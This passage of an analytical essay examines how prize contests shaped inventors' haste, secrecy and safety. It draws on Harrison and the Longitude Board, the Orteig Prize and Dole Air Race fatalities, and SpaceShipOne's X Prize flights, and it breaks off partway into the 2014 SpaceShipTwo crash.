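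The dates do not show that Harrison worked faster because a rival had appeared. The mathematician Tobias Mayer sent word of his improved lunar tables to Britain around 1755, and Harrison applied for his trial about five years later. But Harrison had commissioned the experimental watch before Mayer's news arrived, and by 1760 he had a finished timekeeper that worked better than his clocks.

Harrison finished a clock within the two years he had promised, but it was flawed, and he could withhold it because nothing obliged him to enter it. A closing date might have forced him to choose between a trial he expected to fail and giving up any chance of the reward.

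The grants let Harrison keep working, but they may also have slowed him down, since he could be paid again without finishing. After he had spent 19 years on his third clock, the Board had begun to doubt that he would produce a practical solution. *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (Nicholas, 2015) found that the timing of the Board's progress payments did not systematically affect when chronometer inventors entered the field or took out patents. That finding does not cover how fast or carefully they worked.

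Harrison could work slowly because he had no rivals and no deadline, and the grants helped him afford to. All three conditions held for most of his career, so his case cannot show which mattered most. It also provides little evidence about physical safety, because clockmaking put nobody in danger and the officers on a trial voyage still navigated in their usual way.

### The error on the voyage to Lisbon

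History Today's *Longitude* describes one failure that did go unreported at the time. Documents that came to light much later indicate that H1 reached Lisbon with an error far larger than a prize trial would have allowed. The article dates the voyage to 1737 but also places it nearly a year before the commissioners' first meeting, which fits the 1736 date that Royal Museums Greenwich gives.

The two accounts are compatible. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, the outward voyage started poorly, but the clock was running more reliably by Lisbon, and the return went much better. Near England, Harrison correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course. That success would have been easier to remember than the earlier error.

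No one knows why the error wasn't made public. The Lisbon voyage was not the trial that the Act required, and the commissioners may have learned of the problem privately. Harrison may have concealed it to secure the £500 grant. But he may have had no part in keeping it quiet, and he did tell the commissioners that he wanted to build a better clock.

### From the sea trials to the demand for an explanation

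Judges could test a timekeeper without understanding it, but they had to understand a theory to test it. In January 1737 the Royal Society decided that it could do nothing for another claimant, John Philip Baratier, if he kept his proposal secret, according to its *Copy of a minute on John Philip Baratier's proposal for determining longitude*. Harrison could let visitors watch his clocks run without teaching them how to make one. Benjamin Franklin paid to see the clocks in 1757.

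Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica in 1761. The watch seemed to do well, and the ship's captain asked to buy the next one. But the Board needed reliable observations of local time at both ends of the voyage to measure the watch's error. Two commissioners objected that someone had moved an instrument at Portsmouth between the morning and afternoon observations. The Board found the trial insufficient and ordered a second voyage.

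In *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767), Harrison wrote that he had asked to name someone to check the calculations, and then for a copy of them, and that the Board refused both requests. When Parliament obtained the papers three years later, he wrote, two of the three calculations proved nothing and the third was in his favour.

In 1763, before the second voyage, a special commission set out to "discover" the watch, meaning to uncover how it worked. According to *James Short and John Harrison* (Bennett, 2014), Harrison would have to take the watch apart, answer experts' questions, teach other craftsmen to make similar watches and take part in "experimental exhibitions", a term he said baffled him. He objected that he could not afford workmen to make duplicates. The telescope maker James Short was the only member of the commission who took his side.

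Some of what looked like secrecy may have been an inability to explain. Harrison wrote so obscurely that a reviewer of his 1775 treatise offered "translations" of it. Bennett also shows that skilled telescope makers, including Newton, could not fully describe in words how to polish a mirror. Rivals suspected the astronomer William Herschel of hiding methods that he had tried for years to write down. A disclosure rule that requires only a written description may therefore fail even when the inventor is willing to share the method.

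Before his watch H4 sailed to Barbados in 1764, Harrison wanted the instructions to state that he would receive the reward if it succeeded. By his account, Lord Sandwich, then presiding over the Board, replied that this was unnecessary because success would leave no doubt that Harrison was entitled to the money. The watch kept time within the strictest limit. In February 1765 the commissioners accepted the result, but then recommended new conditions for payment.

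Parliament enacted them that May. Harrison would receive the first £10,000 after explaining the watch and handing over his timekeepers. The Board's draft put the new payment at £7,500, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison*. The £2,500 awarded in 1762 brought the total to £10,000. He would get the rest, less earlier payments, once other timekeepers had proved accurate to within half a degree.

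Harrison explained the watch under oath to six appointed experts and the Astronomer Royal, finishing on 22 August 1765, about 15 weeks after the Act passed. He later wrote that the commissioners had promised to keep the explanation private so that he could seek rewards from foreign governments. Less than a month after he finished, one of the six experts published an account in the newspapers. The Board later printed the drawings.

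The offer of £10,000 for an explanation quickly produced one, after the demands of 1763 had failed. The second half of the reward worked less well. The new Act did not specify how many copies were required or how they would be tested. Harrison complained that it took seven months to settle the number and another eleven for the Board to propose a trial, which would consist of ten months at Greenwich and two aboard a ship. He regarded the second half of the reward as "lost for ever". Meanwhile, the Board hired the watchmaker Larcum Kendall to copy H4 and refused to lend the original back to Harrison, who wanted to use it to find cheaper ways of making the parts.

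Harrison appealed to King George III, and in 1773 Parliament granted him another payment. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, the total was generous but less than he thought he was owed. The Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* records that Parliament then rewrote the criteria for future claimants.

### Whether the Board changed the rules

Harrison argued that he had earned the £20,000 when the ship reached Barbados. He asked why Parliament had specified a trial at all if the commissioners could always add conditions. Oxford University Press' *How John Harrison invented the first portable precision timekeeper* (2020) supports him. On this view, Parliament in 1714 wanted to learn whether any method could work, and it could have paid for cheaper versions later.

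The Board replied that one successful watch did not solve the problem for the navy. H4 might have succeeded by luck, or because Harrison had a talent no one else could match. If ordinary watchmakers could not produce such watches at a reasonable price, the method was hardly "practicable and useful". Harrison answered that the watchmaker Thomas Mudge had told Parliament he could make them equally well, and that the price might fall to about £100 each within a few years.

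Later events give each side some support. H4 never went into regular production, and later makers, especially John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw, developed the cheaper chronometers that ships came to use. Historians disagree about how much those makers took from H4. The 2017 Oxford University Press article calls the later design "quite different", while the 2020 one rejects this and says that H4 contained several essential parts that others worked from.

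The original purpose of the rewards also favours the Board to some extent. Howes notes that "discover" could mean "disclose", and that the two mathematicians who petitioned for the rewards hoped to be paid for making their method public. The Act also left the commissioners to judge whether a method was practicable. But it included no warning that a winner would have to train competitors or supply copies, and the Board encouraged Harrison for decades without setting either condition.

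The Board had a good reason to want the design, but it asked too late. A contestant who knows the disclosure rule in advance can decide whether the reward is worth giving up the secret. By 1765 Harrison had spent most of his working life on the project and could only accept or refuse the new terms. Sponsors of some later contests, including the Netflix Prize and the Vesuvius Challenge, required disclosure from the start.

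### Maskelyne as judge and rival

The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne had tested the lunar-distance method at sea and become its leading advocate. The Board sent him to Barbados to make the observations for H4's trial, which also tested two astronomical methods. In 1765 he became Astronomer Royal and therefore a commissioner. The next year the Board sent H4 to his observatory at Greenwich for further tests.

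The watch gained nearly 20 seconds a day there, and Maskelyne concluded that it could not be relied on to keep longitude within a degree for six weeks. Harrison replied that a steady gain does no harm if the navigator knows it and subtracts it. In one six-week period the watch gained 11 minutes 50 seconds, or 16.9 seconds a day. Without a correction, that would put a ship's longitude out by almost three degrees. With the correction, Harrison said, the watch stayed within the Act's limits in any six weeks, except in severe frost or in positions it would never take at sea.

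The correction is sound in principle, but Harrison left out the conditions in which the watch did worst. He had never tested it at freezing point, because he believed the space between a ship's decks never got that cold. Maskelyne hinted that Harrison had wanted a West Indies trial because the watch could pass it whether or not it was generally useful. Harrison called this an atrocious charge and pointed out that Parliament had chosen the route. A contestant can build for the test the rules describe without being dishonest.

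Harrison also accused Maskelyne of having a financial interest in the lunar tables. He complained that Maskelyne checked the watch against a clock that Maskelyne alone controlled, and that the elderly officers sent to witness the checks could barely climb the hill to the observatory.

Historians have largely defended Maskelyne. Howes argues that he wanted more data and knew from experience that the lunar method was cheaper and better tested. Schaffer's *Chronometers, charts, charisma* (2014) describes the watch and the lunar method as complementary at sea, where Captain James Cook's navigators used lunar observations to reset their watch. Maskelyne himself said that H4, when used with lunar observations, was "a useful and valuable Invention". He also could not have started the dispute as a commissioner, because the Board had rejected the Jamaica trial and demanded an explanation of the watch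 before he joined it.

Even if he was scrupulously fair, he still had a conflict of interest. His commitment to a competing method would have been a problem even without any money at stake, and a ban on financial ties, like the one for judges of US federal contests, would not have covered it. The Board's minutes often rest on his notes, according to the Cambridge Digital Library, so neither the minutes nor Harrison's angry pamphlet is a neutral account.

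### Patents, grants and the headline reward

Besides seeking the Board's money, chronometer inventors could take out patents, which required them to describe their inventions. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, compiled data on these inventors and found heavy patenting. They argue that the prize drew key inventors into the field, progress payments helped fund their research, and patents encouraged them to disclose their work.

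Nicholas also found that patenting rose after Parliament abolished the Board in 1828, as makers refined the chronometer. This fits the argument that inventors did not need the Board's rewards to publish their designs. But growing demand for chronometers may also explain the rise, and it is impossible to tell from the number of patents what inventors would have kept secret without patents. Patents also do not always contain enough detail for another craftsman to copy the work, for the reason Bennett gives.

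Howes goes further, arguing that the £20,000 prize achieved little and that the grants made the difference. Governments in Spain, France and the Dutch Republic had offered large longitude prizes without success. Harrison had apparently been working on clocks for over a decade before he approached the commissioners, and he perfected his timekeeper with three decades of their support. Mayer was born nine years after the Act and sent his results to Britain only after his friends kept urging him. Parliament had blamed slow progress partly on a "want of money for trials and experiments".

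Good evidence shows that the grants sustained Harrison's work, but there is less evidence that the headline reward was unimportant to him. In 1767 he wrote that he had spent nearly forty years working "on the Faith of an Act of Parliament". He was claiming the money at the time, so he had a reason to say this, but he also fought for it for years after he could have retired. Burton and Nicholas's conclusion that the prize attracted key inventors also counts against Howes. The same Act created both the reward and the fund for trials, so it is hard to know what either would have achieved alone.

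If Howes is right about the grants, Harrison's patience is weak evidence that a large winner-take-all prize leaves contestants free to be careful. For most of those years he had public funding and no serious competitor, so he could put off the decisive trial until he was ready.

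## The Orteig Prize and the Dole Air Race, 1919–1927

John Harrison could wait until his watch was ready, but the pilots who gathered in New York in May 1927 to fly to Paris had rivals at the next airfield. Those who entered a race to Hawaii that August had both rivals and a set date to meet. Both contests offered the winner $25,000, and most of the aircraft used the same make of engine, so their prize rules can be compared more closely than those of most historical contests.

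The Orteig Prize, later the model for the Ansari XPRIZE, paid only the first team to fly non-stop between New York and Paris. Each team chose its own day. The Dole Air Race from California to Hawaii had a common start and paid $10,000 for second place. Six people died in pursuit of the Orteig Prize and ten in connection with the Dole race. The higher toll in the Dole race is puzzling, because a prize for second place narrows the gap between the winner's and runner-up's payoffs and should reduce haste.

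### Fonck's overloaded aircraft

Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, first offered his prize in 1919. The offer ran for five years and nobody took it up, according to *The Orteig Prize* (Brady, 2002). Orteig renewed it in June 1925, and the first serious attempt came 15 months later.

René Fonck, France's leading fighter pilot of the First World War, commissioned a three-engined aircraft from the designer Igor Sikorsky. It never weighed more than 20,000 pounds in test flights, but at take-off on 21 September 1926 it weighed more than 28,000. The cabin had leather panels and a divan that turned into a bed, and the aircraft carried four men, though Sikorsky thought two would have been enough. During the take-off run it hit a bump and began to lose its extra wheels, one of which broke the rudder. With no brakes, it ran off the end of the runway and burned, killing the radio operator, Charles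 Clavier, and the mechanic, Jacob Islamoff.

Sikorsky wanted more tests. The sponsors wanted them done faster because the good flying weather was ending, and Sikorsky's company had run out of money. This was corner-cutting, but there is little sign of racing. Brady describes no other team that was close to leaving in September 1926, and the prize would still have been available the next spring. The surplus weight had more to do with comfort and show than with speed.

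### Two crews lost in the spring of 1927

By April 1927 there were serious competitors for the Orteig Prize. The American naval officer Noel Davis surprised the other teams by announcing that his aircraft was ready to fly. He had kept the work secret, and the factory had built the aircraft in under six weeks.

Davis's aircraft first flew on 9 April. He said then that testing would take "a month or six weeks". Four days later a rival aircraft, the Bellanca *Columbia*, set an endurance record of 51 hours, more than enough to reach Paris. Davis and his co-pilot, Stanton Wooster, made their final test, with full tanks, on 26 April, 17 days after the first flight. The aircraft was already 1,130 pounds heavier than Davis had wanted. The heaviest fuel load it had lifted before was 5,000 pounds, and that morning it carried 9,000. It barely cleared the ground, stalled in a turn and came down in a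 marsh, where both men died in the cockpit.

The shortened timetable is the best evidence of racing among the Orteig deaths, although Brady does not say why Davis moved faster than planned. Davis still tested the plane with the load raised in stages, as Fonck's crash had persuaded him to do, and he died during the last test, which carried the heaviest load.

The French pilots Charles Nungesser and François Coli, by contrast, tested their aircraft for about three weeks but never at full weight. Nungesser knew that a fully loaded take-off was dangerous and wanted to risk it only once. Davis's death suggests that this was a reasonable judgment and not just a way to save time. But the two men may also have been in a hurry. Coli had left a project whose aircraft would not be ready until August to join Nungesser, whose aircraft would be ready much sooner.

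They left Paris on 8 May, and the aircraft touched down twice before it stayed in the air. Witnesses last saw it heading out to sea from Ireland. No one knows what went wrong, so their deaths are not evidence for or against any rule.

Contestants were secretive about their preparations, but they could not hide crashes, and newspapers reported each one in detail. In May the three teams in New York kept their camps "closely guarded", according to a cable in a New Zealand newspaper, Papers Past's *THREE 'PLANES READY*. The same cable described Nungesser's disappearance as a stimulus to the other pilots, who were "highly nervous" that a rival would leave first.

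### How Lindbergh prepared

Charles Lindbergh, a 25-year-old airmail pilot, ordered his aircraft on 28 February 1927. His team hurried, and the aircraft was ready in 60 days. His account from that year, published online by Standard Ebooks as *San Diego–St. Louis–New York*, describes factory staff who often worked 24 hours without rest and a chief engineer who once spent 36 hours at the drawing board.

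Fonck had added weight, but Lindbergh saved it by flying with one engine and no navigator and by trimming the edges off his maps. Leaving out the navigator let him carry enough extra fuel for about 300 more miles. He tested the aircraft with increasing loads, adding about 50 gallons of fuel at a time, and then flew overnight from San Diego to St. Louis as a rehearsal.

Yet Lindbergh stopped the load tests at 300 gallons of fuel and left for Paris with 450. Like Nungesser, he first took off with a full load on the day of the attempt.

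On the evening of 19 May the Weather Bureau reported that the Atlantic was clearing. Lindbergh did not sleep that night. In the chapter *New York to Paris* (Standard Ebooks), he recalled that the field was soft from rain in the morning and that he passed about 20 feet above a telephone line, with what he thought was a fair margin of speed. He attributed his decision to leave to the weather, the waning moon and the approaching foggy season, and did not mention his rivals.

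Two of them were nearby. Time reported that both aircraft had been "pronounced fit" and were waiting for good weather. *Columbia* could have left a week earlier, but its owner, Charles Levine, refused to start on Friday the 13th. He then fell out with his crew over a contract, and one of them got a court order grounding the aircraft. The polar explorer Richard Byrd was still testing because his backer insisted. Brady reports that Lindbergh was surprised to see so little activity at their camps that morning. If Lindbergh had hit the telephone line, historians would probably list his sleepless night and incomplete load tests among the causes of the crash.

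### The 60-day rule and the value of being first

The Orteig rules required 60 days' notice of an attempt, which Lindbergh had not given. The trustees waived the requirement at Orteig's request and paid Lindbergh on 16 June.

Lindbergh therefore took off without a secure claim to the money. If he knew the rule and expected the trustees to enforce it, that would be good evidence that he valued being first more than the prize money. His 1927 chapters on the preparations and the flight do not discuss the rule. He may also have had reason to expect leniency. On the day he landed, Orteig's son, the secretary of the prize committee, cabled him officially about the prize, and The Pittsburgh Press announced that he had won it.

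Two rival teams, Byrd's and *Columbia*'s, still flew to Europe within six weeks of Lindbergh's success, although the Orteig money was gone. Byrd had never registered for the prize. *Columbia*'s crew had missed the filing deadline, but Levine expected about $75,000 from other sources, three times the purse. He went along on the flight, as Montague recounts in *How Not To Fly The Atlantic*. The plane's main compass failed after about 200 miles, and he and his pilot, Clarence Chamberlin, carried on with a cheaper one instead of turning back. A Brooklyn business group had offered $15,000 for reaching Berlin, but fame was probably the larger attraction.

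The outside rewards also limited the notice rule's effect. Strict trustees could have refused to pay Lindbergh, but crowds would still have greeted him in Paris, so a pilot who wanted fame would have had little reason to wait.

### From an open offer to a race

Two days after Lindbergh landed, two Honolulu newspapermen urged James Dole, who had made a fortune from canned pineapple, to sponsor a flight to Hawaii. Dole announced his prizes on 25 May. Accounts differ on when a common start became part of the plan. Montague writes that Lindbergh was invited to enter at any time in the next year, and Van Hare writes in *The Disaster Derby* (2012) that the offer became a race when 15 entrants signed on. An *Aviation History* article on HistoryNet lists a 12 August start among the original terms.

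By August, the Dole entrants could no longer be the first to fly to Hawaii. Two Army officers had done it in June, and the airmail pilot Ernie Smith followed in July with a navigator, Emory Bronte. According to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Lessons Learned, the 1927 Dole Race*, Smith had chosen to give up a chance at Dole's money for the glory of getting there first. The Dole entrants still had the cash and a good deal of publicity to gain.

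### Inspections and a four-day delay

Dole wanted rules that would ensure the race "may cost no brave man either his life or limb", according to Hawaii Aviation's *Arthur C. Goebel*, an extract from a 1966 history. The safety conditions for entry were a life raft, emergency rations, an approved navigator and 15% more fuel than the flight should take. Ben Wyatt, a Navy officer, examined the navigators.

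The day before the planned start, the officials disqualified six crews. Wyatt then had the race postponed to 16 August so that those crews could try again. Dole objected. Papers Past's *PACIFIC AIR RACE* reports that some pilots thought the inspectors too strict and complained to the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover. By 15 August nine crews had passed.

The inspections almost certainly saved lives. On the day of the race, officials rejected the *City of Peoria* because they expected it to run out of fuel about 300 miles short of Hawaii. The owner was furious, but the two fliers were reportedly relieved. The winner, Arthur Goebel, later said that Wyatt had saved some contestants from being lost at sea.

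Enforcement was uneven, however. The pilot Auggy Pedlar started despite having flown fewer than the required 200 hours, according to HistoryNet. Martin Jensen, who finished second, was not sure he would have an aircraft until five days before take-off. Mechanics fitted it with a makeshift fuel system that had no gauge, and the inspectors passed it. The crew could be sure that the tank was full only by pumping until petrol spilled out, and the navigator chain-smoked while they did this.

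Four days gave teams enough time to replace a navigator or add a tank, but not to prove a new aircraft at full weight or teach a pilot to fly blind. Two aircraft crashed on take-off on 16 August, though nobody was hurt. Wyatt's examinations dealt mainly with navigation, but cloud was at least as dangerous as navigational error. Goebel and Jensen both fell into spins when they lost sight of the horizon, but they were stunt pilots and knew how to recover. Of the four aircraft that flew on towards Hawaii, only Goebel's had a two-way radio.

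### The ten deaths

Only five of the ten people died in the race itself.

| Date in August | Aircraft | Who died | What happened | Connection with the start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | *Spirit of John Rodgers* | George Covell and R. S. Waggener | Hit a cliff in fog on the way to Oakland | Possible: the start was two days away |
| 12 or 13 | *Angel of Los Angeles* | Arthur Rogers | Jumped when the aircraft dived on a local flight | Possible, but new designs were always risky to test |
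| 16 | *Golden Eagle* | Jack Frost and Gordon Scott | Vanished after a clean take-off | None apparent |
| 16 | *Miss Doran* | Auggy Pedlar, Vilas Knope and Mildred Doran | Turned back with engine trouble, left again and vanished | Strong |
| 19 | *Dallas Spirit* | William Erwin and Alvin Eichwaldt | Reported a spin while searching for the missing crews | Weak: the race was over |

The San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Dole Air Race Artifacts* also counts 10 deaths. The Pan Am Historical Foundation counts 12, including two Army fliers who died in the search.

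*Miss Doran* is the clearest case of haste. Its engine misfired soon after take-off, and Pedlar returned to Oakland. Mechanics changed the spark plugs while Mildred Doran, a 22-year-old teacher travelling as a passenger, wept and the navigator urged her to stay behind. The aircraft left again that afternoon. Without a common start, the crew could have taken a day to find the fault and make a test flight, but three competitors were already over the Pacific. Haste may not have caused the aircraft's disappearance, however, because nobody knows whether the engine failed again or the crew got lost.

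Erwin made the search flight partly to compete for a separate $25,000 prize for flying from Dallas to Hong Kong. He needed to reach Hawaii to continue, and planned to look for the missing crews on the way.

### Why more people died in the Dole race

Part of the puzzle disappears when the number of teams is taken into account.

| | Orteig Prize | Dole race |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 6 | 10 |
| Period in which they occurred | September 1926 to May 1927 | 10 to 19 August 1927 |
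| Teams | 6 main competitors | 15 in the draw for starting places |
| Teams that suffered a death | 3 | 5 |
| Crews that flew out over the ocean for the prize | 2 | 4 |
| Crews lost over the ocean | 1 | 2, plus the later search flight |

Half the Orteig teams suffered a death, compared with a third of the Dole teams. If all the teams had faced the same risk, the Orteig teams would still have had at least three of the eight fatal accidents about 40% of the time, so the counts cannot show that either contest was more dangerous to enter. The rates also depend on which teams are counted. Brady lists only the main Orteig competitors, and at one point there were at least five French teams, so a fuller list would lower the Orteig rate. The Dole draw included a pilot who never obtained an aircraft.

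More people died in the Dole race than in the Orteig contest, and within ten days, largely because it brought so many crews to one ocean at one time. The common start can also explain some of the deaths. It removed any advantage in leaving before a rival was ready, which crews in New York had feared their rivals would do, but it put pressure on teams that were behind. Dole gave 79 days' notice of the original date, and Lindbergh needed 81 days from ordering his aircraft to leaving for Paris. The notice was just about enough for a pilot who already had a detailed plan and funding and started at once. It was far too short for Jensen, who could not choose a later day.

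Inexperience explains less about the deaths in the Dole race than the race's reputation suggests. Pedlar had been more of a wing-walker than a pilot, but Erwin, Frost and Rogers were former military fliers, and Covell and Waggener were serving naval officers. One of France's most famous airmen also died pursuing the Orteig Prize. Few pilots had flown all night over water and in cloud, so ordinary flying experience gave limited protection.

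The route to Hawaii was harder to navigate than the route to Paris. Lindbergh calculated that he could reach Europe more than 300 miles off course and still have enough fuel to get to Paris. HistoryNet estimates that the Army crew would have missed Hawaii with an error of more than 3.5 degrees, or about 150 miles over that distance. Jensen circled for two and a half hours until his navigator could get a position from the sun, and landed with about five gallons of fuel left. A navigation error could explain the loss of *Golden Eagle*, which had safety equipment and a radio receiver, and perhaps the loss of *Miss Doran*. It does not explain Rogers's death, which happened on a local flight.

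This comparison does not show that second prizes make contests more dangerous, because the Dole race also differed from the Orteig Prize in its route, start, entrants and inspections. Even with a second prize, 13 of the 15 teams would receive nothing. The second prize may even have encouraged stragglers, because *Miss Doran*'s crew could still hope for $10,000 with one competitor ahead of them.

### Ocean flights without a prize

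Long flights over water were dangerous in 1927 with or without a prize. In September *Old Glory* vanished on its way from Maine to Rome, on a flight that a newspaper had paid for. The three men aboard included Lloyd Bertaud, who had obtained the court order against Levine in May. In December *The Dawn* disappeared between New York and Newfoundland with four people aboard, including Frances Grayson, who hoped to be the first woman to cross the Atlantic by air. Byrd's crew came down in the sea off France in July, and Smith and Bronte ran out of fuel over the Hawaiian island of Molokai, but both crews survived.

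These flights are too few, and too skewed toward famous ones, to establish a normal death rate, but they show that crews took great risks for publicity alone. By contrast, the Army's flight to Hawaii in June followed years of work on long-distance navigation, and the general who approved it forbade any public announcement, so the crew had no crowd or published date to satisfy. Their radio equipment still failed soon after take-off, and they had to find the islands by other means.

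Corner-cutting was also common in everyday flying, where pilots had no rival to beat or prize to win. In *The Spirit of St. Louis*, Lindbergh described carrying mail in rebuilt warplanes for a company that could not afford proper lights. One night in 1926, his only flare failed to drop when he needed to land, and he was trapped above fog until his fuel ran out. He parachuted out, and the plane crashed. Pilots brought habits like these to the ocean flights, so some of the shortcuts they took there may have had little to do with the prizes.

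## The Ansari and Google Lunar XPRIZEs

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis modelled the X Prize for private spaceflight on the Orteig Prize, but nobody died flying for the X Prize. During later work on the winning craft's successor, an explosion killed three people in 2007 and a crash killed a test pilot in 2014. The X Prize foundation's prize for a Moon rover put no crew at risk. Its organisers moved the deadline several times and closed the contest in 2018 without a winner.

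### The rules and the insurance policy

The X Prize Foundation, now called XPRIZE, announced the contest in 1996. The foundation promised $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to an altitude of 100 km twice within two weeks. A team could fly one pilot and carry ballast in place of the two passengers. According to HowStuffWorks' *Behind the X Prize*, the crew had to return without broken bones and the ship without severe damage, and the team could replace no more than 10% of the ship's parts, not counting fuel, between flights.

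These conditions gave contestants a strong reason to bring the craft home intact, because a team that wrecked it on the first flight could not make the second. But the two-week limit encouraged haste, because a team that found a fault on its first flight had to understand and fix it within 14 days or pay for an extra flight.

The foundation did not have $10 million, so it bought a "hole-in-one" insurance policy, the kind golf clubs buy when they offer a jackpot at a tournament. The insurer keeps the premium if nobody succeeds and pays the prize if somebody does. The policy expired at the end of 2004, and according to a foundation press release carried by SpaceNews, teams had to complete both flights by 1 January 2005. The deadline therefore depended on how long the foundation could buy insurance for, rather than on how long a safe spacecraft would take to build.

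### Secrecy before and after the unveiling

Scaled Composites, the aircraft designer Burt Rutan's company in Mojave, California, registered for the contest in January 1997 and kept its spacecraft secret until a public roll-out on 18 April 2003. The test pilot Brian Binnie recalls in Air & Space Magazine's *Confessions of a Spaceship Pilot* that the company hid the project under the code name Tier One.

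The company went quiet again after the roll-out, according to The Space Review's *SpaceShipOne*. That September, Rutan told a meeting of test pilots that his policy was to show finished work on the website immediately but never to discuss future schedules. Three days earlier, SpaceShipOne had stalled and rolled unexpectedly in a glide test. Nearly a week after the test, the website still had nothing about it.

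The X PRIZE Foundation's *ANSARI X PRIZE Team Summary Sheet*, which Scaled approved for release, marks the craft's weight, payload and rocket thrust as "not disclosed". Its list of test flights describes the first powered flight, in December 2003, as an ambitious success but does not mention that the landing gear collapsed when Binnie touched down.

The prize may have encouraged some of this secrecy, since the foundation let teams keep technical details private and Scaled had about two dozen rivals. But Scaled also kept most of its other projects confidential, because they belonged to its customers. Rutan also kept quiet about his backer, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, though knowing Allen's name would have been of little use to rival engineers.

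Not announcing its schedule probably made it easier for the company to be careful, because it could postpone a test without embarrassment. The company also had no financial reason to hurry. Rutan said he had not started the project until he had all the funds to finish it, whereas Sikorsky's company had run out of cash before Fonck's crash in 1926.

The clearest rush in the programme was to meet an anniversary. Rutan wanted the first powered flight on 17 December 2003, a century after the Wright brothers first flew and more than a year before the prize expired. Binnie writes that in the five weeks before that date the team made two glide flights and a ground run of the rocket motor, and that it had also enlarged the tail. He calls the effort "a stunning exhibition of pure willpower".

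### The trim failure of June 2004

SpaceShipOne first reached space on 21 June 2004, with Mike Melvill as pilot. The Space Review's *SpaceShipOne makes history* describes how close the flight came to failing. When the engine lit, the craft rolled 90 degrees left and then, as Melvill corrected, 90 degrees right. He was reaching to shut the engine down when he regained control. Later in the climb, the trim system, which adjusts the tail surfaces at supersonic speed, malfunctioned and threw the craft off course. Melvill switched to a backup and passed 100 km by 124 metres.

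Rutan called the trim fault the most serious safety problem of the programme. The Space Review reported that he promised not to fly again until the team had found and fixed the cause. The team later concluded that Melvill had driven a trim surface against its stop while correcting a roll caused by wind. By late July, Rutan was saying that the team understood the problems and did not need to modify the craft.

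The next flight came 100 days after the June one. IEEE Spectrum's *X Prize Upate* (2004) describes Rutan as determined not to rush and says he set aside a long period to study the craft's aerodynamics. This is good evidence of patience, but the team spent the time on analysis rather than test flights. Rutan had said in June that he might make one or more extra flights before trying for the prize, but he made none. The June flight had not carried the weight of two passengers, so the craft first took its full load to space on a prize attempt. Lindbergh, too, had first taken off fully loaded on the day he left for Paris.

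### Twenty-nine rolls, then five days

On 29 September, about 50 seconds into the engine burn, SpaceShipOne began to roll, at worst turning once every two seconds. Melvill shut down the engine 11 seconds before it would have stopped automatically, and the craft still reached 103 km.

Accounts differ on whether Melvill took a risk to qualify for the prize. The Sun Journal reported that an engineer advised him by radio to shut down the engine as soon as possible and that he hesitated. It quoted Rutan as saying that Melvill "hung in for a few seconds" to make sure of the altitude. Rutan denied this three days later in a statement reprinted in *Rutan explains SpaceShipOne rolls* (Harwood, 2004). He said Melvill had been watching a display of the craft's predicted peak altitude, was already reaching for the switch when the call came, and obeyed at once. In both versions, Melvill kept the engine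 on during the first rolls. It is unclear from either version what he would have done if the display had predicted 98 km, which was too low to qualify.

Rutan also argued that the rolls were less dangerous than they looked. He said the air was by then too thin to put much stress on the structure, and that nearly all the rolls happened almost outside the atmosphere, where Melvill could stop them with gas thrusters. This is plausible, but Rutan had good reason to sound calm, since he was defending his own design two days before it was due to fly again.

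He did admit that the craft had a "known deficiency" that could make it roll in a side wind. According to The Space Review's *Rolling towards history*, he said on the day of the flight that there was nothing to fix, held a safety review, and confirmed the next evening that the second flight would be on 4 October. IEEE Spectrum reported that over the following days his engineers studied the flight data and changed the sequence of rudder movements for the climb. Binnie replaced Melvill as pilot and flew to almost 112 km without a roll, winning the prize.

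The team flew again after five days. Its first flight would still have counted if it had waited the full 14, until 13 October, and no rival was about to launch. The prize organisers had circulated 4 October as a tentative date before the first flight, so the two-week rule does not explain the quick return. The change worked, but five days is a short time to diagnose a control problem in a crewed rocket, and one smooth flight could not show how much safety margin the craft had.

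Allen and Rutan had also secured part of the outside reward before the first prize flight. On 27 September, two days before that flight, Richard Branson's Virgin Group announced that it would license the technology. Branson planned a five-person craft that would carry tourists by 2007 for $200,000 each, according to The Seattle Times' *Houston, we have a winner* (2004). The deal made losing the purse less costly for Allen and Rutan, though a fatal crash on camera might have ended the deal.

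### How the rivals behaved

Contestants had to give the foundation 60 days' notice of an attempt. Scaled's notice became public on 27 July, in a press release carried by Spaceflight Now, so its rivals had nine weeks' warning.

Only one of the other teams, the da Vinci Project, tried to respond in time. This volunteer team from Toronto planned to launch a rocket from a balloon on 2 October. Its craft had never flown, so its first flight would have been an attempt at the prize. About a week beforehand, the team postponed the launch because key components had not arrived, according to The Space Review's *Now what?*. The plan suggests that a team that was far behind was willing to skip test flights, as the racing models predict, but it did not fly without the missing parts.

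Two other contestants, Armadillo Aerospace and Space Transport Corporation, lost uncrewed test rockets on the same day in August 2004. Those crashes are not evidence of recklessness, because an uncrewed test is the right place for an unproven rocket to fail. The Space Review judged that only Scaled and da Vinci were close to flying, so the deadline put little pressure on these two teams.

### The explosion of 2007

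Scaled went on to build SpaceShipTwo, a larger craft for Virgin Galactic, Branson's space tourism company. On 26 July 2007, Scaled's staff were testing the flow of nitrous oxide, which supplied oxygen to the rocket motors of both craft. The test was not meant to ignite anything, but the tank exploded, killing Eric Blackwell, Todd Ivens and Charles May and injuring three other people.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, cited Scaled for several violations, including a failure to train its workers properly in the hazards of nitrous oxide. It fined the company less than $30,000. Scaled could not establish exactly what set off the explosion. It changed its tank design and handling procedures, and published safety guidelines on nitrous oxide that other companies could use.

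Rutan said after the accident that the company had thought the test safe because it had run many like it for SpaceShipOne. This is the most direct connection between the prize project and the deaths. The successful tests had made a dangerous substance seem familiar. But any earlier project with the same motor could have had that effect, even without a prize.

### The crash of 2014

SpaceShipTwo broke up over the Mojave Desert on 31 October 2014, during its fourth powered flight. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, died. The pilot, Peter Siebold, who had also flown SpaceShipOne, survived with serious injuries.

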